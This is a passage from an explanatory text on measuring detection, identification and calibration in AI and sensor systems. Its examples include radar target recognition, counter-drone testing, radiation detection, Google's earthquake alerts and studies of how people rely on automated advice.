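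| Level | What the observer can tell | Line pairs for a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something is there | 1 |
| Classification | It is a tracked vehicle | Not one of Johnson's levels |
| Recognition | It is a tank | 4 |
| Identification | It is a T-72 tank | 6.4 |

A digital image needs at least two pixels for each line pair. For a vehicle three metres wide, detection therefore needs pixels no larger than 1.5 metres, recognition about 38 centimetres and identification about 23 centimetres. By this rule, a satellite image with 50-centimetre pixels can easily show that a vehicle is there but gives less than an even chance of recognising it as a tank. Johnson's numbers come from human observers, so they are only a rough guide to what a trained model can do. But because identification needs finer detail than detection, one system can score well at detection and badly at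 identification on the same image.

Sources use "detection" and "identification" in different ways. CEN's *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a European test method for systems that detect drones, defines classification as telling a drone from an aeroplane or a balloon, and identification as naming the model, such as a DJI Phantom 4. But its chapter on performance uses "identification" to mean classifying objects of interest. In radar, the meaning of "detection" has changed. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage design from 1993. The first stage discards areas that obviously contain no target, the second separates real targets from clutter, and the third works out their type. Early papers often called only the first stage detection, while recent ones include the second. A detection score from the 1990s may therefore include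 many false alarms that a modern score would exclude.

Knowing a drone's model doesn't reveal whose it is. *Integrated sensing, communications, and identification for low-altitude economy* (Zeng, Wang and Liang, 2026) distinguishes identifying an aircraft's type from identifying the individual aircraft, which a regulator needs to do to tell authorised drones from unauthorised ones. The paper proposes small radio devices that would work like electronic number plates. A drone without one would still be hard to judge, since it could belong to an attacker or to a hobbyist who never fitted the device. CEN uses a separate term, verification, for judging how dangerous a drone is from features such as a camera or an explosive charge.

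### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix shows which types a system mistakes for which. In the invented example below, a model has detected 1,000 vehicles. Each row is a true type, and each column is a label the model gave.

| | Labelled lorry | Labelled tank | Labelled launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Really a lorry** | 873 | 9 | 18 | 900 |
| **Really a tank** | 6 | 72 | 2 | 80 |
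| **Really a launcher** | 3 | 2 | 15 | 20 |

The correct labels lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and add up to 960, so the overall accuracy is 96%. The bottom row shows that the model labelled 15 of the 20 real launchers correctly, or 75%. The launcher column shows that it used that label 35 times and was right 15 times, or 43%, and that more of those 35 were civilian lorries than real launchers.

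The overall accuracy doesn't show this because lorries make up 90% of the vehicles and the model labels nearly all of them correctly. Some testers average the accuracies for the three types, which gives 87% here. This average gives launchers as much weight as lorries, but a lorry labelled as a tank still counts the same as a lorry labelled as a launcher.

If some errors do more harm than others, testers can multiply the count in each cell by a weight for that harm. If labelling a lorry as a launcher is 50 times as harmful as any other error, the 18 mislabelled lorries account for 900 units of harm and the other 22 errors for 22. A second model that mislabelled half as many lorries as launchers but made twice as many other errors would be less accurate, at 94.7%, but would do only about half as much harm. The weights are a matter of judgement, and the agency that will use the labels is better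 placed to choose them than the developer.

Like a detector's precision, a label's precision depends on how common each type is. If the test set had contained equal numbers of lorries, tanks and launchers, about 94% of the same model's "launcher" labels would have been correct, instead of 43%. The matrix above leaves out detection errors. Testers can include them by adding a column for vehicles the model missed and a row for detections where there was no vehicle.

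### Radiation sources in city streets

A set of measures from radiation detection separates the levels unusually clearly. Police and security agencies drive radiation detectors through cities to look for lost, stolen or smuggled material. An alarm alone isn't much use, because a patient who has just had a medical scan can set one off. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, which software can use to identify it.

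The Radiological Anomaly Detection and Identification dataset (RADAI), built by three US national laboratories and Louisiana State University, simulates such drives. It has 300 runs for training and 300 for testing, each about an hour long. Because the streets and sources are simulated, testers know exactly which sources were present. *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments* (Bachleda, Minar and colleagues, 2026) gives the following measures, in which an encounter is one pass by a radioactive source.

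| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| True detection rate | detected encounters ÷ all encounters |
| True classification rate | correctly classified detections ÷ detected encounters |
| True identification rate | correctly identified encounters ÷ all encounters |

The third rate is the product of the first two. If a detector passes 200 sources, detects 100 and correctly identifies 80 of those, its rates are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. A fourth measure is the number of false alarms per hour of driving where there is no source.

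Bachleda and colleagues turned the gamma-ray data into images and trained three kinds of neural network on them. They tested the networks against an older statistical method, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which compares each measurement with templates of known sources. The table gives the results when each method was limited to less than one false alarm per hour. The last column is the identification rate divided by the detection rate.

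| Method | True detection rate | True identification rate | Share of detected sources identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.433 | 0.295 | 68% |
| NMF | 0.415 | 0.263 | 63% |
| Vision transformer | 0.369 | 0.230 | 62% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.288 | 0.212 | 73% |

The rates look low partly because the dataset's designers made the sources faint enough that existing algorithms would find about half of them with one false alarm every eight hours. The multilayer perceptron, the simplest of the networks, was the best at identifying the sources it detected, but it detected the fewest and so identified the fewest overall.

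The published classification rates don't fit the formula. The paper reports 0.397 for the convolutional network, but multiplying that by the detection rate gives 0.172 instead of 0.295. The numbers make more sense if all three rates are shares of all encounters. "Classification" may then mean choosing the right family, such as medical or nuclear material, and "identification" the exact source. On that reading, the convolutional network put 99% of the nuclear sources it detected in the right family but identified only 64% exactly. The difference could matter a great deal, since the nuclear family includes both depleted uranium, which can't fuel a bomb, and weapons-grade plutonium. A reader who took the published classification rate as a share of detections would conclude that the network gets most of its detections wrong.

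A stricter limit on false alarms changed the ranking. At less than one false alarm every eight hours, the convolutional network detected only 16% of the sources but identified 86% of those. NMF detected 30% and identified 68% of those, so it identified more of the sources overall (20.3% against 13.9%). The network's identification accuracy probably rose because only the strongest and clearest sources still passed its threshold. A developer could therefore improve identification accuracy by making a system ignore difficult cases, so a tester needs to see the detection rate as well.

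The results also depended on the type of source. With the looser limit, NMF identified 58% of industrial sources, compared with 39% for the convolutional network. The network did better on nuclear material, identifying 31% against NMF's 21%. Bachleda and colleagues suggest that templates work well for industrial isotopes because their gamma-ray peaks are distinct. An agency worried about stolen plutonium might therefore choose a different method from an agency looking for lost industrial equipment.

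The scoring is lenient about location. An alarm counts as a detection if it comes within 80 seconds of the detector's closest approach to the source. A vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers almost 670 metres in that time, so a team could identify the isotope correctly and still have several streets to search.

### Mean average precision

Most research on finding objects in images reports a single score, mean average precision (mAP), which mixes errors of location with errors of type. To calculate it, testers first compare the box the model drew with the box a person drew around the same object. They divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union. A detection usually counts as correct if the ratio is at least 0.5 and the type is right.

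For each type, testers then go through the model's detections from highest score to lowest, plotting precision against recall after each one. The area under that curve is the average precision for the type, and mAP is the mean over all types.

Suppose two models each search images containing 50 tanks and 50 lorries. The first draws good boxes around all 100 but labels 10 tanks as lorries and 10 lorries as tanks. The second labels every vehicle correctly but places 20 boxes badly, 10 for each type. For tanks, both models have 40 correct detections, 10 false ones and 10 misses, and the same is true for lorries. If their confidence scores rank the correct and false detections in the same order, both models have the same mAP. An analyst would probably prefer the second, because a badly placed box still leads to the vehicle and has the correct label.

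The location test is much harsher on small targets. If a box 100 pixels wide and high is two pixels too far right and two too low, the ratio is 0.92. For a box 10 pixels wide and high, the same shift gives 0.47, and the detection counts as wrong. Vehicles in satellite images are often about that size, so a low mAP may mean only that the boxes are slightly off.

Averaging over types stops common types from dominating the score, as they can in overall accuracy, but it doesn't show which types the model confuses. Testers can find this out from the same test by first scoring the boxes without regard to type, then making a confusion matrix for the boxes that matched.

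### Why high benchmark scores can mislead

Radar researchers have long tested identification on an image collection called MSTAR, which the Pentagon funded in the 1990s. In its standard test, a model has to tell ten types of military vehicle apart. Neural networks have scored above 99% since about 2016, so the test can no longer show much difference between good systems. It has about 2,400 images, so a model that scores 99.5% identifies only about ten more of them correctly than one that scores 99.1%.

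The test is also easier than real work. Each picture shows one vehicle in the middle, so the model doesn't have to find it, and the radar views the test and training vehicles from almost the same angle above the horizon (15 and 17 degrees, respectively). Zhou and colleagues note that an earlier review of whole recognition systems relied mainly on settings like MSTAR's rather than on cluttered cities or scenes with several targets.

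Zhou and colleagues propose judging radar recognition on accuracy, generalisation, robustness and efficiency. Accuracy covers both detection and classification. Generalisation means coping with new target types, other sensors and few training examples. Robustness means coping with jamming, partial cover and changes in the target's pose. Efficiency means running quickly on the limited computers of a satellite or aircraft. MSTAR's standard score measures only part of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also call for fairer and more comprehensive benchmarks. This seems right, though harder benchmarks need ground truth for vehicles in cluttered places, which is expensive to collect.

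### Testing counter-drone systems

Airports, prisons and armed forces buy systems that detect, track and identify drones, and sellers have often quoted a single high percentage for their performance. Geert De Cubber, who leads robotics research at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told Janes (2023) that several companies claimed to see 90% or 95% of drones. He called such claims "worthless" without a standard test. A sensor that detects 95% of large drones over a quiet field may do much worse with small ones over a city, and the percentage doesn't measure whether the sensor can tell a drone from a gull.

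The academy developed a common test method with police forces, research institutes and companies from across Europe, in an EU-funded project called COURAGEOUS. CEN published the method as a workshop agreement, which is not an official European standard. It covers ten scenarios, including a prison, an airport, a stadium and a land border, and the project tested it in three trials. The method has separate sets of measures for detection, tracking and identification.

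Tracking means following a drone's successive positions, and CEN expects an update at least every second. Tracking links detection and identification, because a system usually attaches its identification to a track. If two drones cross paths and the system swaps their tracks, a police drone may end up with the intruder's label, even though the system detected both drones and identified them correctly at first.

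In a trial, a "red team" flies drones along planned paths, some straight and some zigzag, while the systems under test record what they detect. Every drone carries the same model of GPS logger, and testers use its record as ground truth instead of the planned path, since wind pushes drones off course. The loggers' clocks also have to agree with those of the systems under test. A drone in one of CEN's sample scripts flies at 20 metres per second, so a one-second error would make a perfect track look 20 metres wrong. Some tests may include devices that generate fake drones, to see whether the systems report them as real.

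Ideally, testers run all systems on the same flights at the same time, so that each faces the same weather, birds and radio noise. Radars can interfere with each other, so they have to take turns, and testers record how conditions change in between. Testers score only each system's output, which lets a buyer compare a radar with a camera, but the scores won't show why either one failed.

*An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions* (Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related method from the Dutch research organisation TNO, which also worked on the CEN document. Each user gives every measure a weight, and the weighted scores add up to a total. This lets a prison and an airport rank the same systems differently, but the total can hide a low score on one task. Suppose detection has a weight of 0.5, tracking 0.2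 and identification 0.3. A system that scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50 gets a total of 0.805, and one that scores 0.80, 0.85 and 0.80 gets 0.81. A prison where any drone is an intruder would probably prefer the first. At a stadium where police and broadcasters fly their own drones, the first system would be a poor choice, because it gets identification right only half the time. A buyer can avoid this problem by setting a minimum score for each task before calculating the total.

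### Positive identification

In military use, positive identification generally means reasonable certainty that an object is a legitimate target under the law of war and the rules of engagement. It is a standard for making decisions, and "reasonable certainty" has no agreed percentage. High identification accuracy helps meet the standard but isn't enough by itself, because a correctly identified army truck may be carrying wounded soldiers.

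Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that warning and positive identification were a "no-fail mission". At the time, NGA was running at least three tests of "multimodal" AI, which links what a vision model detects in an image with information held as text. He expected it to make positive identification faster and more complete, partly because different sources provide different information. For example, an image may show a vehicle's type, while an intercepted radio message may show whose it is.

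Combining sources can also reduce errors. In the confusion matrix above, the model labelled 35 vehicles as launchers, and 15 of them (43%) were. Suppose a second source, such as a radar image, confirms 80% of real launchers and wrongly confirms 5% of other vehicles. It would confirm 12 of the 15 launchers and 1 of the 20 other vehicles, so 12 of the 13 confirmed labels (92%) would be correct, but three real launchers would be left unconfirmed.

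As with repeated looks, this works only if the errors are independent. Suppose that 10 of the 20 wrongly labelled vehicles are lorries carrying long steel pipes, which look like launchers on both camera and radar. The second source confirms all 10, plus 5% of the other 10. Only 12 of the 22 or 23 confirmed labels are then right, or about 53%. Errors can also coincide because two reports come from the same original image, or because an enemy has built a decoy with the shape, metal and heat of a real launcher.

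Testers can check whether two sources make the same mistakes by running both on the same objects and counting how often both are wrong. If each misidentifies 10% of the objects and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of them. If both are wrong on 6%, they share a weakness, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. The test set has to include decoys and civilian vehicles that are hard to identify, or it will miss the cases in which the errors coincide.

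### Google's earthquake alerts in Türkiye

An earthquake warning system can detect an earthquake but misjudge its magnitude, which is equivalent to a wrong label and can make the detection almost useless. This happened to Google's Android Earthquake Alerts on 6 February 2023. When motion sensors in many stationary phones in an area record shaking that fits an earthquake, Google's servers estimate its location and magnitude and choose between two alerts. "Be Aware" is an ordinary notification for weak shaking. "Take Action", for moderate or stronger shaking, fills the screen and makes a loud noise even if the phone is silenced.

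When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye at 4:17 in the morning, Google's Android alert system detected it but estimated its magnitude at 4.5 after 7.1 seconds, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. The estimate never rose above 4.9, and a magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases about 22,000 times as much energy as that. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reported that the system sent only 469 "Take Action" alerts. About half a million people got a quieter alert, which would not have woken anyone whose phone was on Do Not Disturb. More than 55,000 people died in that earthquake and a second one the same day. A test that scored only detection would have counted both earthquakes as successes.

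The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* lists three causes that Google found. The software looked at too short a stretch of data, too many phones gave noisy readings, and phones vibrated when they received an alert, which disturbed the measurements. Engineers extended the period from 10 to 30 seconds, made the system choose phones more carefully and stopped "Be Aware" alerts from making phones vibrate.

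They then ran the improved software on data from the same earthquake. It estimated a magnitude of 4.6 after 6.3 seconds and reached 7.4 after 24 seconds. In this simulation, 10 million phones got a "Take Action" alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning, and 67 million got "Be Aware". This is a very large improvement, but the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in that earthquake, so the simulation is weaker evidence than a test on a new earthquake would be. Speed is also still a limit, because the most damaging waves travel roughly 80 kilometres in 24 seconds and people near the epicentre would have felt them before the estimate reached 7.4.

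Other methods also struggled with this earthquake. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* applied EPIC, the fast algorithm that ShakeAlert uses, to both of that day's earthquakes. EPIC's highest magnitude estimate was 6.72 for the magnitude 7.8 earthquake and 7.26 for the second, smaller one.

Google measures the accuracy of its magnitude estimates by their median absolute error. Testers compare each estimate with the magnitude in an earthquake catalogue and take the median difference, ignoring whether each difference is positive or negative. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that this error fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years for the system's first estimates. Most earthquakes are small, however, and a few very large errors barely change a median. If nine estimates are wrong by 0.2 and one is wrong by 2.9, as in Türkiye, the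 median is still 0.2. Ignoring the sign also mixes overestimates, which cause unnecessary alerts, with underestimates, which leave people without a warning. Reporting signed errors separately for large earthquakes would be more useful.

A magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul, on 23 April 2025. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, found in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) that the improved system detected the earthquake 5.3 seconds after it began and alerted more than 16 million users. The abstract gives 90% true positives and 99% precision "overall", but these figures apply only to the "Be Aware" alerts.

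| | "Be Aware" (weak shaking) | "Take Action" (moderate or stronger shaking) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert in time | 90% | None |
| Alert too late | Very few | 1% |
| No alert of this kind | 9% | 99% |

The percentages describe everyone in the places concerned, including people without an Android phone. About 8 million people were in areas with at least moderate shaking. Some 117,000 of them were in places that got a "Take Action" alert, 7 to 18 seconds after moderate shaking began. Most of the 8 million were in places that had already received "Be Aware", so in a confusion matrix they would count as people who needed the urgent alert and got the mild one.

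Mousavi and colleagues blame the magnitude estimate, which stopped at 6.04 and so put most of the urgent-alert area over the sea. But an error of 0.16 is smaller than the median error Google reports for its first estimates. The formula that turns magnitude into expected shaking may also have contributed, because soft ground made the shaking unusually strong in some places. People in those areas need the system to choose the right alert, and a small magnitude error doesn't guarantee that it will.

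The earthquake struck at 12:49 p.m., when most people were awake to see a notification. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night the milder "Be Aware" alert would largely have failed to wake people, and that judging the system mainly by these alerts hides this problem.

An aftershock about two minutes after the main earthquake showed how difficult it can be to establish ground truth for magnitude. The phones detected it, and the system estimated its magnitude at 4.1, too low for an alert. Three seismological agencies gave it magnitudes of 4.7, 5.3 and 5.9. Testers can score the detection because the agencies agreed that there had been an earthquake, but the magnitude error could be anything from 0.6 to 1.8.

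## Confidence scores and explanations

Precision and identification accuracy describe a system's whole record, but a duty officer has to judge a single alert. Developers therefore often attach a confidence score to each alert, and sometimes an explanation, such as a coloured patch over the part of an image that most influenced the model. But a detector may score alerts at 0.9 when only 70% of them are right, and a convincing explanation can lead people to accept a wrong alert.

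### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its alerts are right as often as its scores imply. For example, about 90% of the alerts it scores at 0.9 should be right. If an agency checks 200 of those alerts against ground truth and finds that only 140 (70%) were right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that score.

A gap of that size can reverse a decision. In the earlier strike example, hitting the wrong vehicle was nine times as bad as letting the right one go, so the break-even probability was 0.9. A commander who trusted the scores would expect striking all 200 vehicles to do about as much harm as striking none. But striking them all would mean 60 wrong strikes at nine units of harm each, or 540 units, compared with 140 units for letting 140 real targets go.

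Testers repeat the check for other scores, usually after grouping alerts with similar scores. Here are invented results for 1,000 alerts from the same model.

| Average score | Alerts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 0.50 | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct alerts in each group against the group's average confidence score. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the share correct and the average score, with each group weighted by its share of the alerts. For this model, ECE is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.07.

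The ECE is only 0.07, but the largest gap is among the highest scores, which people are most likely to act on. The number of alerts in each group also matters. If the agency had checked only ten alerts scored at 0.9 and found seven right, the gap would again be 0.20, but a perfectly calibrated model would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance. With 200 alerts, chance isn't a realistic explanation for a gap that large.

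A model can also have a perfect ECE without helping anyone choose which alerts to check first. In the table, 570 of the 1,000 alerts are right, so a model that scored every alert at 0.57 would have an ECE of zero. The Brier score also takes into account how well the scores separate right alerts from wrong ones. For each alert, testers subtract the outcome (1 if the alert was right, 0 if it was wrong) from the score and square the result, then average the squares over all alerts. A lower Brier score is better. A right alert scored at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total before averaging, while a wrong alert with the same score adds 0.81.

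The model in the table has a Brier score of 0.250, slightly worse than the 0.245 of the model that gives every alert 0.57. Its alerts with higher scores are right more often, but its overconfidence outweighs this benefit. Changing its scores of 0.9 to 0.7 and its scores of 0.7 to 0.6 would lower its Brier score to 0.239.

### Location and missed objects

Calibration is harder to define for a detector that searches an image than for a model that labels a cropped picture. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) sets out the usual approach, which compares a detector's scores with its precision, the share of its detections that are correct. But whether a detection counts as correct depends on how closely its box has to match the real object, so the same scores may look well calibrated when testers require an overlap of 0.5 and overconfident when they require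 0.75.

Calibration can also vary across the image. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) tested a standard detector on everyday photographs and found that its calibration error depended on an object's size and position, and grew towards the edges. An overall calibration figure can hide this variation. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.8 to 100 vehicle detections in the middle of satellite tiles and 100 at the edges, where the tile boundary cuts some vehicles in half. If 90 of the first group and 70 of the second are correct, overall accuracy is 80%, which matches the scores, even though the detector is underconfident in the middle and overconfident at the edges.

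D-ECE, a version of ECE for detectors, finds such differences by grouping detections by position and size as well as by score. It needs far more data than ECE because dividing score, horizontal position and vertical position into ten groups each makes 1,000 combinations, many of which will contain only a few detections.

None of this accounts for objects the detector missed. A detector that found 10 of 100 launchers, and scored those ten correctly, could be perfectly calibrated. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists three newer measures designed for detectors and notes that none of them deals with misses. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) proposes a stricter definition, in which every part of the image needs a confidence value matching the chance that an object is there, even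 if that value is zero. By this definition, a launcher the detector missed counts against its calibration. Testers who use an ordinary calibration measure should also report recall.

### Correcting the scores

Engineers can often correct overconfidence without retraining the model. A simple and common method, temperature scaling, converts each score *p* to log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), divides by a constant called the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of alerts that have known outcomes and were not used for training.

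For the model in the table, a temperature of about 2.6 would turn 0.9 into 0.70, turn 0.7 into 0.58 and leave 0.5 unchanged. These values are close to the observed shares. Other methods fit a more flexible curve, or a series of steps, but need more data. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* adds the position and size of the box to the correction, which can then lower the confidence score more for a detection at the edge of a tile than for one in the middle.

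Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores. If a model scores a tractor higher than a tank under a net, the tractor will still score higher afterwards.

The correction also stops working when conditions change, and a change in prevalence is enough, as it is for precision. If half the items in the calibration set were launchers, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is a launcher. In a search where only 1% are launchers, the same evidence gives odds of 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. Engineers can calculate this adjustment if they know the new prevalence. If snow or new camouflage has changed the images the model receives, they need fresh images with ground truth, and until then the old scores may be too high or too low.

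### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and controls how often that set contains the true one. Suppose an agency wants the set to include the true type for at least 90% of vehicles. Testers take 99 vehicles of known type that the model hasn't trained on, and record the score the model gives each one's true type. They sort these scores from highest to lowest and take the 90th. (The general rule is to take the score ranked 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, where *n* is the number of known vehicles.) If that score is 0.15, then for each new vehicle the software will list every type that scores at least 0.15.

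A vehicle with scores of 0.55 for launcher, 0.35 for lorry and 0.10 for tank would get the answer "launcher or lorry". A commander can then see that a lorry is still a serious possibility. The answer might contain a single label for a clear picture and all three for a blurred one.

The method works even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, but it assumes that the known cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Vehicles photographed in summer are not exchangeable with vehicles photographed in snow, and an enemy who learns which features the software uses can deliberately break the assumption.

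The 90% is also an average over all vehicles. If there are 98 lorries for every 2 launchers, a system could reach 90% by including the right answer for 91% of the lorries and only 41% of the launchers. Testers can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each type, if they have enough known launchers.

A related method, conformal risk control, can limit the share of a fire that a map leaves out. *Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping* (2026) applied it to predictions of where wildfires would spread. Three families of models covered between 7% and 72% of the fire with ordinary probability thresholds, but all three covered at least 95% with conformal risk control.

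The method lowers the threshold, which enlarges the danger zone, until the average share of fire missed in past cases is small enough. To keep the expected share below 5%, the threshold has to satisfy:

(*n* × average share missed + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.05

With 199 past cases, the average share missed can be no more than about 4.5%, which includes an extra margin to allow for the limited number of cases.

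A poor model can meet this limit by drawing an enormous zone. In the wildfire study, models that treated each location as a row in a table needed zones 4.2 times as large as models that used the spatial layout of the data. Over-broad zones can cause "shadow evacuations", in which people who aren't in danger leave and add to the traffic. The guarantee is again an average, so a model could reach 95% by covering nineteen fires completely and missing a twentieth completely. It also assumes exchangeability, so coverage could fall below 95% in a season of unusually dry winds.

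### Types of explanation

A confidence score doesn't show an analyst what to check. An explanation can, if it points to something visible in the image.

The most common type of explanation is a heat map, which colours each part of an image by how much it affected the model's answer. For a vehicle labelled as a launcher, the brightest colour might cover the long tube on its back. Some software instead outlines and labels pieces of evidence, such as the tube and the four axles. Another approach shows similar examples from the training images. An analyst who sees five launchers beside a new vehicle may notice that all five have a tube and the new one doesn't.

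Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, can write explanations such as "a long cylinder on an eight-wheeled chassis, parked beside a support vehicle". These are easy to read, but often a separate model writes them after the detector has made its decision. The text may then describe the image correctly without explaining why the detector raised the alert.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the model's answer. Suppose a detector has learned to associate launchers with the double fences around missile bases, and it labels a lorry beside such a fence as a launcher. A written explanation that mentioned the lorry's long chassis would be persuasive but unfaithful, whereas a heat map that highlighted the fence would be faithful and would give the analyst a good reason to reject the alert.

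### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

One common test deletes the evidence that the explanation highlights and measures how far the score falls. For a heat map of a suspected launcher, it could work like this:

1. Record the model's score for the original image, say 0.90.
2. Divide the image into small patches and rank them by their brightness on the heat map.
3. Replace the top patch with ordinary ground from other images, run the model again and record the drop in the score.
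4. Repeat with the top two, three, four and five patches replaced.
5. Average the five drops.
6. Do the same with patches chosen at random, for comparison.

Suppose the scores after steps 3 and 4 are 0.70, 0.55, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. The drops are 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, which average 0.41. If random patches give an average drop of 0.05, the heat map marks something the model relies on. If they give 0.38, the heat map is hardly better than chance.

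*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same calculation to software that detects cyberattacks on drones, replacing up to five features of the drone's data with values drawn from the training set. Realistic replacements matter because a black square in a satellite image, for example, is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the square itself may lower the score.

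The test is weaker when a heat map covers the whole vehicle, because deleting the vehicle will lower the score whichever part of it the model used. Methods developed for ordinary photographs may also not suit satellite images, so Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined ten measures of explanation quality, including faithfulness, in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*. One likely difficulty is that a photograph usually has one main subject, while a satellite scene labelled "port" contains ships, cranes and warehouses. Deleting the ships may barely change the score even if the model used them, because the cranes are still there.

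An alert can be wrong even when its explanation is faithful, and people may not notice the error. Testing whether they do requires an experiment with people, which developers rarely run. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports how few papers in the field test explainability with people.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

People can over-rely on automated advice by following it when it is wrong (automation bias), or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right (algorithm aversion). Both mistakes have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, in which errors by the Patriot missile system's software combined with a practice of defaulting to its automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes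 a case of under-reliance in 1988, when the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected this and shot it down.

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Researchers measure this by asking people for their own answer, then showing them the system's advice and letting them change their minds. They count only cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice, because someone who already agreed with the advice may not have relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible outcomes. The table adds invented numbers for an analyst who judges 100 alerts and disagrees with the software on 30.

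| First judgement and advice | Analyst switches | Analyst keeps first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst wrong, software right | Correct AI reliance: 12 | Incorrect self-reliance: 8 |
| Analyst right, software wrong | Over-reliance: 3 | Correct self-reliance: 7 |

Researchers summarise these outcomes in two measures, whose formulas appear in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

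relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

This analyst's two scores are 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6 and 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. Someone who always followed the software would score 1 and 0, and someone who always ignored it would score 0 and 1, so a single "trust" score can't replace the two.

The two measures don't show whether the analyst and the software do better together than either would alone. Suppose both were right on 65 of the other 70 alerts and both wrong on 5. With the software's help, the analyst ends up right on 84 alerts, compared with 75 alone. But the software alone would have been right on 85, so the analyst's judgement made the final result slightly worse. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends comparing the joint result with the software's result alone, the human's result alone, and the best result anyone could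 get by combining the information in both.

Definitions of over-reliance vary. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines it as the share of wrong advice that matches the person's final answer, even when the person made the same mistake independently. By that definition, the analyst over-relied on 8 of 15 wrong alerts, or 53%. Counting only the wrong alerts that differed from the analyst's independent answer gives 3 of 10, or 30%.

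### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they made ten identifications, with parts of the aircraft hidden and only 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

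People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their predicted chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among beginners, overconfidence among people with some knowledge, and better judgement among the most experienced.

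The pattern fits that interpretation, but switching isn't necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Participants also found the task very hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the untimed practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to defend their first answer. The experiment tested descriptions of the adviser's competence, not explanations of its advice.

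Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

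The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the instructions described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may be the reason. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right compared with the public's 52%. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but the two surveys were also three years apart, and the public gained experience with AI in that time.

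The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are probably misleading, because they seem to include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch: the number of trials counted is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. Counting only rounds in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's would be much more useful.

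### Experiments on strike decisions

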